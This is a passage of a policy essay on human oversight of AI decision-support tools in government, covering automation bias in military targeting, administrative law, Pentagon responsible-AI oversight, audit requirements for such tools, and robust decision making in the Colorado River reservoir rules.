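The binding international rules on military targeting predate the use of AI in targeting. Under the laws of war, the people planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether or not they use an AI system such as Maven. But lawyers can disagree about what was feasible, especially when a government had too little time to check because of a deadline it set itself.

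The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. A defence minister who authorises a targeting system probably counts as someone who approves its use, so she should have the training too. More than 50 states have endorsed the Declaration, but it is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether they provide the training.

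UN talks in Geneva have focused on autonomous weapons. In 2019, states there agreed on non-binding principles, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". More recent drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks might eventually lead to a binding treaty, but states had not adopted one by late October 2026. The negotiators work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. They were due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

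Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the Minab strike. The drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack a target without a person intervening. If staff choose a target from a computer's ranked list and a commander approves it, the system does not fit that description, even if nobody checks the list.

The UN also has ten principles for its own use of AI, endorsed in 2022 by the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations. One is that people must be able to decide when to use a system and to override it. The principles also generally forbid organisations to leave life-and-death decisions to AI. These are internal policies rather than laws, and someone harmed by a UN decision usually can't sue in a national court because the UN has legal immunity.

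The principle about overriding fits poorly with pre-agreed triggers for aid, which work partly because officials can't reconsider at the last moment. The 2020 flood scheme in Bangladesh probably avoided this problem, because its forecasts did not come from the kind of AI the principles address and two senior officials had approved the plan beforehand. A UN fund that tied payments to an AI famine forecast would have to decide who could stop a payment and when.

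### Giving up a decision without meaning to

Ordinary administrative law could restrict over-reliance even where no AI law applies. In Britain, if legislation gives a minister a power, she or her department must exercise it unless the legislation lets someone else do so. Officials must also not "fetter" their discretion, which means following a fixed policy without considering the case in front of them. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) argues that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules.

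Suppose a minister has the legal power to decide which countries receive emergency aid. If she approves whatever a private company's software ranks first, she may have improperly delegated her decision to the company. If her own department built the software and she never considers departing from its ranking, she may have fettered her discretion.

English courts let officials adopt a general policy as long as they are willing to listen to reasons for an exception. A minister could therefore adopt a policy of releasing flood aid whenever a river forecast passes a threshold, but if an engineer told her that the gauge was broken, she would have to consider making an exception.

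Courts have rarely tested the argument. Zerilli and colleagues looked at France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that automation bias had not become a major procedural concern in any of them. Their clearest example of public automation going wrong is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that averaged welfare recipients' income over time to calculate how much they supposedly owed the government. If someone earned $26,000 between January and June, then claimed benefits while out of work from July to December, averaging would show her earning $1,000 every fortnight, even while she was claiming. Australian courts found the scheme unlawful, but its method was wrong, so the case does not settle what happens when an official relies too readily on a tool that usually works.

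This law would also be hard to use against a minister who votes to send troops. British courts are reluctant to review decisions about defence and foreign policy. Even if a court heard the case, the minister could say she had considered the forecast carefully, which would be hard to disprove.

Zerilli and colleagues also recommend preventing people from interfering with a machine's output on tasks the machine does much better than they do. That makes sense for adding up the cost of a mission. But if the minister couldn't change the machine's choice of which mission to send, she would give up the discretion that the law requires her to use.

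### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people spotting an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people generally can't do this reliably.

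He argues that the rules then create false confidence. A government may adopt a flawed algorithm because it expects an official to catch the errors. When the official misses one, she gets the blame, although other people chose the algorithm, set her workload and decided that her review would be enough. The company that sold the system can also point out that a human made the final decision.

Oversight can fail even if the official catches many of a tool's errors, because she may also overrule correct answers. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and she corrects four of them. If she also overrules 5% of the 90 right answers, she adds 4.5 new errors, and the total rises from 10 to 10.5. If she overrules only 1% of them, the total falls to 6.9. A government can't predict which result to expect just from having a law that lets her overrule the tool.

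Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would be difficult for secret military systems, although a legislature's intelligence committee might review them in private.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts, but they do not show that oversight always fails. The West Point cadets, for example, rarely followed wrong advice they could check. The quality of oversight seems to depend heavily on who does it and under what conditions.

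### Making oversight work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it warns that adding a human does not by itself improve decisions and should not be a way to avoid accountability. But it says oversight can prevent harm if the overseer has enough time, a suitable interface and real authority to intervene. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it improves outcomes.

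In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Durham, police officers had the authority to disagree with a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but they often followed it.

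The European Data Protection Supervisor proposes that when people rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should treat the tool as if it were making the decisions. A foreign ministry could apply this to a model that ranks countries by their risk of war. If officials accepted its ranking 98% of the time, the ministry would test the model as thoroughly as one that acted alone. Officials who agree with a model that often are likely to accept its errors too, although the high rate of agreement doesn't prove automation bias, since the model may simply be right.

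Some of the EDPS's other suggestions have weaker evidence. For example, the EDPS recommends that tools show confidence scores, but earlier experiments found no consistent benefit from them.

Training may also help. The US Department of Defense sorts its staff into six groups with different training needs, from people who lead AI projects to those who only use the results. In July 2024, Japan's defence ministry published its first AI policy, which says that AI should assist human judgment. Like other governments' policies, it says little about the political leaders who decide whether to use force. They have little time for courses, and many may not know what they need to learn.

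A crisis exercise could be more practical. Staff could give a minister a forecast based on three-year-old data and see whether anyone asks how old the data are. The ministry could also give one official the job of questioning the forecast, so that a junior analyst would not have to risk her career by objecting. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested with ministers. Zerilli and colleagues cite emerging evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy may reduce over-reliance. They also think accountability can help, although the experimenters who tried to make pilots feel accountable found no significant effect.

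### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where witnesses told members of the US House of Representatives that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation.

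Suppose an officer approves all 300 targets on a list during a 12-hour shift. The record shows that a person took part and had an average of 2.4 minutes for each target. She may have checked a very good list or checked nothing. If an audit finds that 5% of the targets were wrong, she approved 15 bad targets and caught none. The approvals alone could not have revealed this. They mainly identify someone to hold responsible, which is the danger Green describes. Admiral Cooper told Congress that humans made the final decisions about targets in Iran, but his statement does not establish whether those people could have found the mistakes.

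The Pentagon has few people whose job is to help prevent this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report to Congress, explains that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees its rules for responsible AI. The military services and defence agencies carry out much of the work. By February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. At that time, the division for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That is one person for every 126 uses, though the division advises those who check the systems and does not check every one itself.

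As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of its 64 planned efforts on responsible AI, and the council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. In a 2025 hearing, Representative Don Bacon said the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary of defense.

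GAO also looked at 10 AI projects. Officials on four of them said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Findings from 10 selected projects can't show how common these problems are across all 378 uses, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

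The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the broadcaster that the memo was not a formal department instruction, although the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow it. A January 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and says the department should use models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations, but its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant positions.

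## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what a tool would need

Laws on human oversight mostly don't specify what a tool must provide before a minister can sensibly rely on it. The cases suggest some answers, but in some of them people relied too heavily on a tool, while in others they ignored good warnings. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

| Case | Who decided | Time available | Feedback | Who controlled the inputs | Failure | What limited it |
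|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile alarms, 1979–80 | Duty officers | Minutes | Within minutes | NORAD | Brief over-reaction | Data direct from the sensors |
| KGB score of Soviet power | The Politburo | Years | None | The KGB | Unclear | Unknown |
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | One duty officer | Minutes | Soon afterwards | The Soviet military | None | The officer's doubts, by his own account |
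| Seabed mining talks | National delegates | Years | None, as no mine has opened | MIT, but delegates could change them | None evident | Delegates tested the assumptions |
| Acid rain talks (RAINS) | European governments | Years | Measurements in later years | Governments and a shared monitoring programme | None evident | Common methods and rival models |
| IMF loan to Greece, 2010 | The IMF's board | About six weeks | Within two years | IMF staff | Neglect of a debt test | Staff put their doubt on record |
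| Somalia famine, 2011 | Donor governments | Eleven months | Months later, in deaths | FEWS NET and its partners | Neglect | The famine declaration |
| Bangladesh flood aid, 2020 | UN officials, in advance | Days | Within days | European and Bangladeshi forecasters | None evident | Money and thresholds agreed beforehand |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | US staff and commanders | Days, for over 1,000 targets | After the strike | US intelligence agencies | Both, according to unnamed officials | Nothing in time |
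| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Battery crews | About a minute | After firing | The US military | Over-reliance built into procedures | Nothing in time |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain | Under four minutes | After firing | The ship's crew | Misreading of a correct display | Nothing in time |
| Leaders' use of chatbots | Presidents and prime ministers | Varies | Rare | AI companies and whoever writes the question | Unknown | Unknown |

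Over-reliance probably led to deaths at Minab and in the Patriot shootdowns, where people had at most a few minutes for each decision. The governments that neglected warnings about Somalia and Greece had weeks or months. They also had reasons to want a different answer, because accepting the warnings meant spending money early on Somalia and refusing Greece a loan.

A short deadline does not always lead to over-reliance. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 also had only minutes, but they could compare the warning with data from the sensors. The people who reviewed the Minab target apparently all depended on the same old record.

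The treaty talks went better. Negotiators there could challenge the models' inputs, but they also had years to do so, so we can't tell from these cases whether openness or time helped more.

Investigators studied most of these cases because something went badly wrong or unusually well. Few people write about the ordinary days when an official reads a correct forecast and acts on it. Readers can use the table to identify factors that may contribute to failure, but not to estimate how often decision-support systems fail.

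### Eleven requirements and how to test them

The next table lists what a tool and the organisation using it would need for calibrated reliance and accountability. An auditor could run each test in the table without knowing whether the final decision was right.

| Requirement | What supports it | Kind of evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated and traceable data | An old military record kept the Minab school on a target list | Case | Draw records at random and trace each to its source and date |
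| Independent channels of evidence | Sensor data exposed NORAD's false warnings | Case | In an exercise, put a false reading into one channel and see whether the other repeats it |
| Accuracy measured on the actual task | West Point cadets responded to a claim about testing that had no link to accuracy | Experiment | Score the tool on recent cases of the same kind, beside a simple rule such as "no change" |
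| Stated uncertainty | The IMF had to judge "high probability" from a single baseline | Case; experiments on confidence scores are mixed | Group past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the event followed |
| Inputs open to rival parties | Seabed delegates could enter their own metal prices | Cases | Ask the other side's analyst to reproduce a result, then change one input |
| A judgment recorded before the advice is seen | Forcing people to pause made them follow less wrong advice, but probably less right advice too | Experiments, with mixed results | Compare the time of the first estimate with the time the official opened the advice |
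| Time and authority to refuse | Minab's reviewers had a few days for a huge list | Case | Divide staff hours by the number of decisions, and find out what happened after past refusals |
| A named decision owner | Nobody can answer for a decision that has no owner | Argument | Ask several people separately who answers for the decision |
| A log that allows reconstruction | Outsiders cannot tell what Maven displayed about the school | Case | Ask an outsider to rebuild what the official saw at a given minute |
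| Independent review afterwards | The IMF's evaluators revealed how its lending rule changed | Case | Check which papers the reviewers requested and did not get |
| Practice in working without the tool | Bainbridge reasoned that plant operators lose skills they no longer use | Argument, with observations of operators | Switch the tool off in an exercise and compare the results with earlier ones |

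Only two of the eleven rest mainly on experiments, and those experiments did not involve ministers. The cases show that a missing safeguard can contribute to a disaster, but because each disaster had several causes, they do not prove that adding the safeguard would have prevented it.

Some of the tests need more data than an auditor might expect. If she draws 60 records from a list of 1,000 targets and finds none out of date, as many as 5% of the records, or 50 targets, could still be out of date. To lower that limit to about 1%, she would have to draw roughly 300 records and find none out of date.

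Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives a 30% chance of renewed fighting on 40 occasions, fighting should follow about 12 times, but any number from 7 to 18 would be unremarkable. A tool that gave the same forecasts could therefore easily pass the test even if the true rate were 20% or 40%. A ministry that gets ten ceasefire forecasts a year would need to pool several years of records, or combine its records with those of other governments, before the test could tell it much about the tool's accuracy.

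Naming a decision owner is easy, but a government can do it badly. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, describes a project there to merge streams of reports into a new decision-support tool. The order came from a deputy who left office days later, and it listed no contact. Offices passed it around for weeks, and the project failed. Canter concludes that people should remain the owners of tasks even when software assigns and tracks the work. He argues from experience, and one failed project is thin evidence. Naming an owner also does little good if she lacks the time and authority to refuse, because she then becomes the person Green expects governments to blame.

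Canter also wants staff to work out what the problem is before they use AI to explore it in more depth. Otherwise, he warns, they may be able to explain their conclusion only by pasting in the model's text. This goes further than recording a first estimate, because an official who writes down a 30% chance of fighting may still be answering the wrong question. The real danger may be, for instance, that the peacekeepers' supply route will close.

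Most of these requirements guard against over-reliance. They would have helped less in Somalia, where donors already had well-founded warnings from a system with a good record. To look for neglected warnings, an auditor could list every warning above an agreed level, then find out who received it, what they did and how long they took. If most warnings led to no action and no written reason for inaction, a more accurate tool would probably not help much.

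A ministry that can afford only a few of the eleven should probably start with data marked with its date, a second channel of evidence and enough staff time. These address the weaknesses that combined at Minab, and a second channel protected the American missile crews. For famine or flood aid, the money should come first.

### Comparing plans without agreed odds

People usually state uncertainty as a probability, but under deep uncertainty the parties have no agreed probability. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for this situation. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The method's uses include planning for water, energy and coastal protection, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great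 Acceleration* (2025).

Robust decision making starts with the plans, whereas the usual approach is to agree on the odds first and then choose the plan with the best average result. The parties set out their goals, the actions available and what they don't know. Analysts then run each plan through a model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to look for the conditions in which it fails. The parties use those results to improve the plans or choose between them. A robust plan does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

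Suppose the foreign minister can respond to the weakening ceasefire by sending nobody (plan A), a small mission (B) or a full force (C). Her staff estimate the total loss from each plan in three futures, counting the cost of any deployment and the harm from fighting.

| Plan | Mild | Central | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody | 0 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| B: small mission | 10 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
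| C: full force | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the probabilities of the three futures are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, A has the lowest expected loss, at 14.5, compared with 15.25 for B and 30 for C. If they are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, B has the lowest, at 15.8, compared with 16.4 for A. The choice between sending a mission and sending nobody therefore depends on whether the chance of the severe future is 10% or 12%, and no one can forecast a war that precisely.

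Regret is the difference between a plan's loss in a given future and the smallest loss any plan would have had in that future. In the severe future, A loses 100 and C loses 30, the smallest loss, so A's regret is 70. B's regret is 10 in the mild future, 5 in the central one and 10 in the severe one. B's largest regret is therefore 10, which is lower than the largest regret of either A or C.

If the other two futures are equally likely, B has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of the severe future is between about 11% and 64%. Two ministers who put that chance at 15% and 50% could therefore both vote for B while still disagreeing about the probability. But if the chance is really 1%, B's expected loss is 12.8, compared with about 6 for A. A government that chose options like B to guard against every remote danger would spend a great deal.

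### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and Mexico also depends on it. The rules for running its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, used a closely related method to compare options for new rules. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty) explains that scientists disagree about how to assign probabilities to the river's future flow.

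For each option, the Bureau simulated 400 sequences of river flow from three starting reservoir levels, for a total of 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. The Bureau worked with experts to set goals, such as keeping the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, and scored each option by the share of futures in which it met each goal.

A program then looked for the flow conditions that best separated success from failure. One option was likely to miss the 3,500-foot goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) From 2012 to 2021, the river averaged 11.8 million. A governor can therefore see that this option would probably fail in another drought like that one, without trusting a forecast of when it will come.

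The Bureau of Reclamation also put a version of its model on a public website, where states, tribes and anyone else could design and test a plan. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans. The Bureau credits the website with a major role in shaping one of the official options. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't measure whether the tool improved people's decisions.

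The states failed to agree on long-term rules in four years of talks, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The federal government then imposed its own rules, which no authority could have done if the parties had been sovereign countries.

Much of the dispute was over who should use less water. The three downstream states offered cuts, while the four upstream states argued that poor snowfall was already forcing them to use less. As in the seabed and acid rain talks, a model could not settle which division was fair.

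### Who chooses the futures

Critics of robust decision making can object that it only moves the judgment to the choice of futures, since whoever chooses them can decide which plan looks robust. In the minister's example, leaving out the severe future makes A the best plan by regret. Adding a catastrophic future, in which A loses 300, B loses 150 and C still loses 30, makes C the best.

Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has the same weakness. Suppose one water plan meets its goal in 95% of the wetter futures and 25% of the drier ones, while another does so in 70% and 45%. If half the futures are dry, the first plan scores 60% and the second 57.5%. If three-quarters are dry, the first scores 42.5% and the second about 51%. The Bureau stresses that it uses its scores to rank options, not to estimate the chance of success, but here the share of dry futures changes the ranking too.

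The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the staff chose the 400 flow sequences. They took 200 from three existing sets and picked 200 more to fill gaps, using a procedure that favours sequences unlike those already chosen. Before picking the last 150 from a set of 5,600, they removed 996 very wet sequences because they doubted the high flows. Otherwise, the procedure might have filled many of those 150 places with unusually wet sequences. Removing them was a reasonable judgment, but it meant that the options were tested against a drier set of futures.

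Other experts wanted more attention to drought. In a letter to the Bureau, Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026) praised its treatment of deep uncertainty but argued that it should judge the options mainly by how they perform in dry and critically dry periods. Half of the years from 2000 to 2025 fell into those two categories. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports similar complaints from experts and water managers.

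Castle and colleagues also objected to the figures for future water demand in the upstream states, which came from a 2016 estimate by those states' own commission and were 40% to 50% above recent use. High demand upstream makes every option look riskier and, at least in the model, puts more of the burden on the states downstream. Castle and colleagues concede in their letter that the effect on the main results in dry years does not appear large. But relying on the states' own estimate raises the same problem that the RAINS modellers faced when governments supplied data about themselves.

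This objection does not make robust decision making worse than a forecast, because a forecaster also has to choose which futures to consider and how to weight them, and a single probability hides those choices. The Bureau published its rules, so critics could identify the choices they disputed. The objection also applies less to the finding about ten-year droughts than to the scores, because that finding depends much less on how many dry futures the staff included.

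Publishing the futures does not help when the analysis leaves out something that matters to the parties. Castle and colleagues complained that the draft put a dollar value on farm losses but not on losses to cities and industry. Nevada later sued over the final plan, and KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that Arizona's water department and the operator of its main canal have asked to join the suit, arguing that the government did not adequately consider the harm from the cuts.

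### Openness against secrecy

The cases differ in how much can be made public. A government can show its rivals a model of acid rain, but not its list of military targets. Publishing a threshold can also help someone cheat, for example by keeping researchers out of a famine area so that they can't collect the data needed to show that the threshold has been met.

Two partial solutions are available. Reviewers with security clearance can run the tests in secret and report the results to a legislature's intelligence committee, though the public then has to trust the reviewers and the committee. Rival governments can also share a model while each enters its own figures in private. With the seabed model, this would have let a delegate test the lowest payment his government would accept without revealing it.

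Secrecy may also make the tool worse. Canter expects AI to spread more slowly on classified networks, which agencies isolate from other systems. The officials who make the most dangerous decisions might then have older tools than their colleagues, and fewer people to check them.

### Speed against checking

Most of the eleven requirements can be met outside the minister's hour. Months before a crisis, her staff can trace the data, test the tool's accuracy, compare the channels and practise without the tool. Reviewers can examine the log afterwards. During the hour, she mainly has to record her own view, look at the second channel and keep enough time to refuse. If staff leave all the checks until the crisis, they will probably skip most of them.

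Speed and full consultation can still conflict, because events can move faster than even a prepared staff. Canter suggests that software might identify when a delay would do more harm than incomplete consultation, and leave some offices out. He acknowledges the political danger, and would limit this to software that follows explicit rules written by people, so that someone can trace why it left an office out. That would help a reviewer afterwards, but it would not prevent harm if the omitted office was the only one likely to notice a school. An agency could reduce this risk by listing in advance the offices that must be consulted whatever the deadline.

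Leaders can move a deadline they set themselves. A captain with an aircraft approaching does not control how long he has, so his protection has to come from the display, training and rules he received before he sailed.

### Pre-commitment against discretion

The new Colorado River plan is meant to combine rules fixed in advance with the freedom to respond to what officials learn later. It sets limits for ten years, including a maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet a year for the three downstream states, or 40% of their normal supply. Within those limits, the government will write new rules about every two years unless the states agree on longer-lasting ones. The Interior Department (2026) issued the first set on 21 August.

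Water managers dislike the uncertainty. Becker, in *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*, quotes Bill Hasencamp, whose agency supplies much of southern California, as saying the agency could cope with a known cut but not with the prospect of another every two years. Reservoirs and desalination plants typically take decades to build. The river's 2007 rules did last almost twenty years and made supplies more predictable, but the Bureau of Reclamation concluded that they had not done enough to stop the reservoirs from falling.

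The plan also has thresholds. If forecasts show Lake Powell dropping below 3,500 feet, officials must consult on what else to do, whereas the flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered the release of money. Consultation makes sense when nobody knows which action will be best, but a trigger is better when officials know what to do and might put it off.

An aid fund or a river authority could divide its decisions on that basis. It would fix the action in advance where delay does the most harm, and change the threshold that triggers it only on set dates. Between those dates, a named person could stop the action if she gave a written reason, such as a broken gauge. If she stopped it in half of all cases, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the rule was wrong or officials had gone back to deciding each case under pressure.
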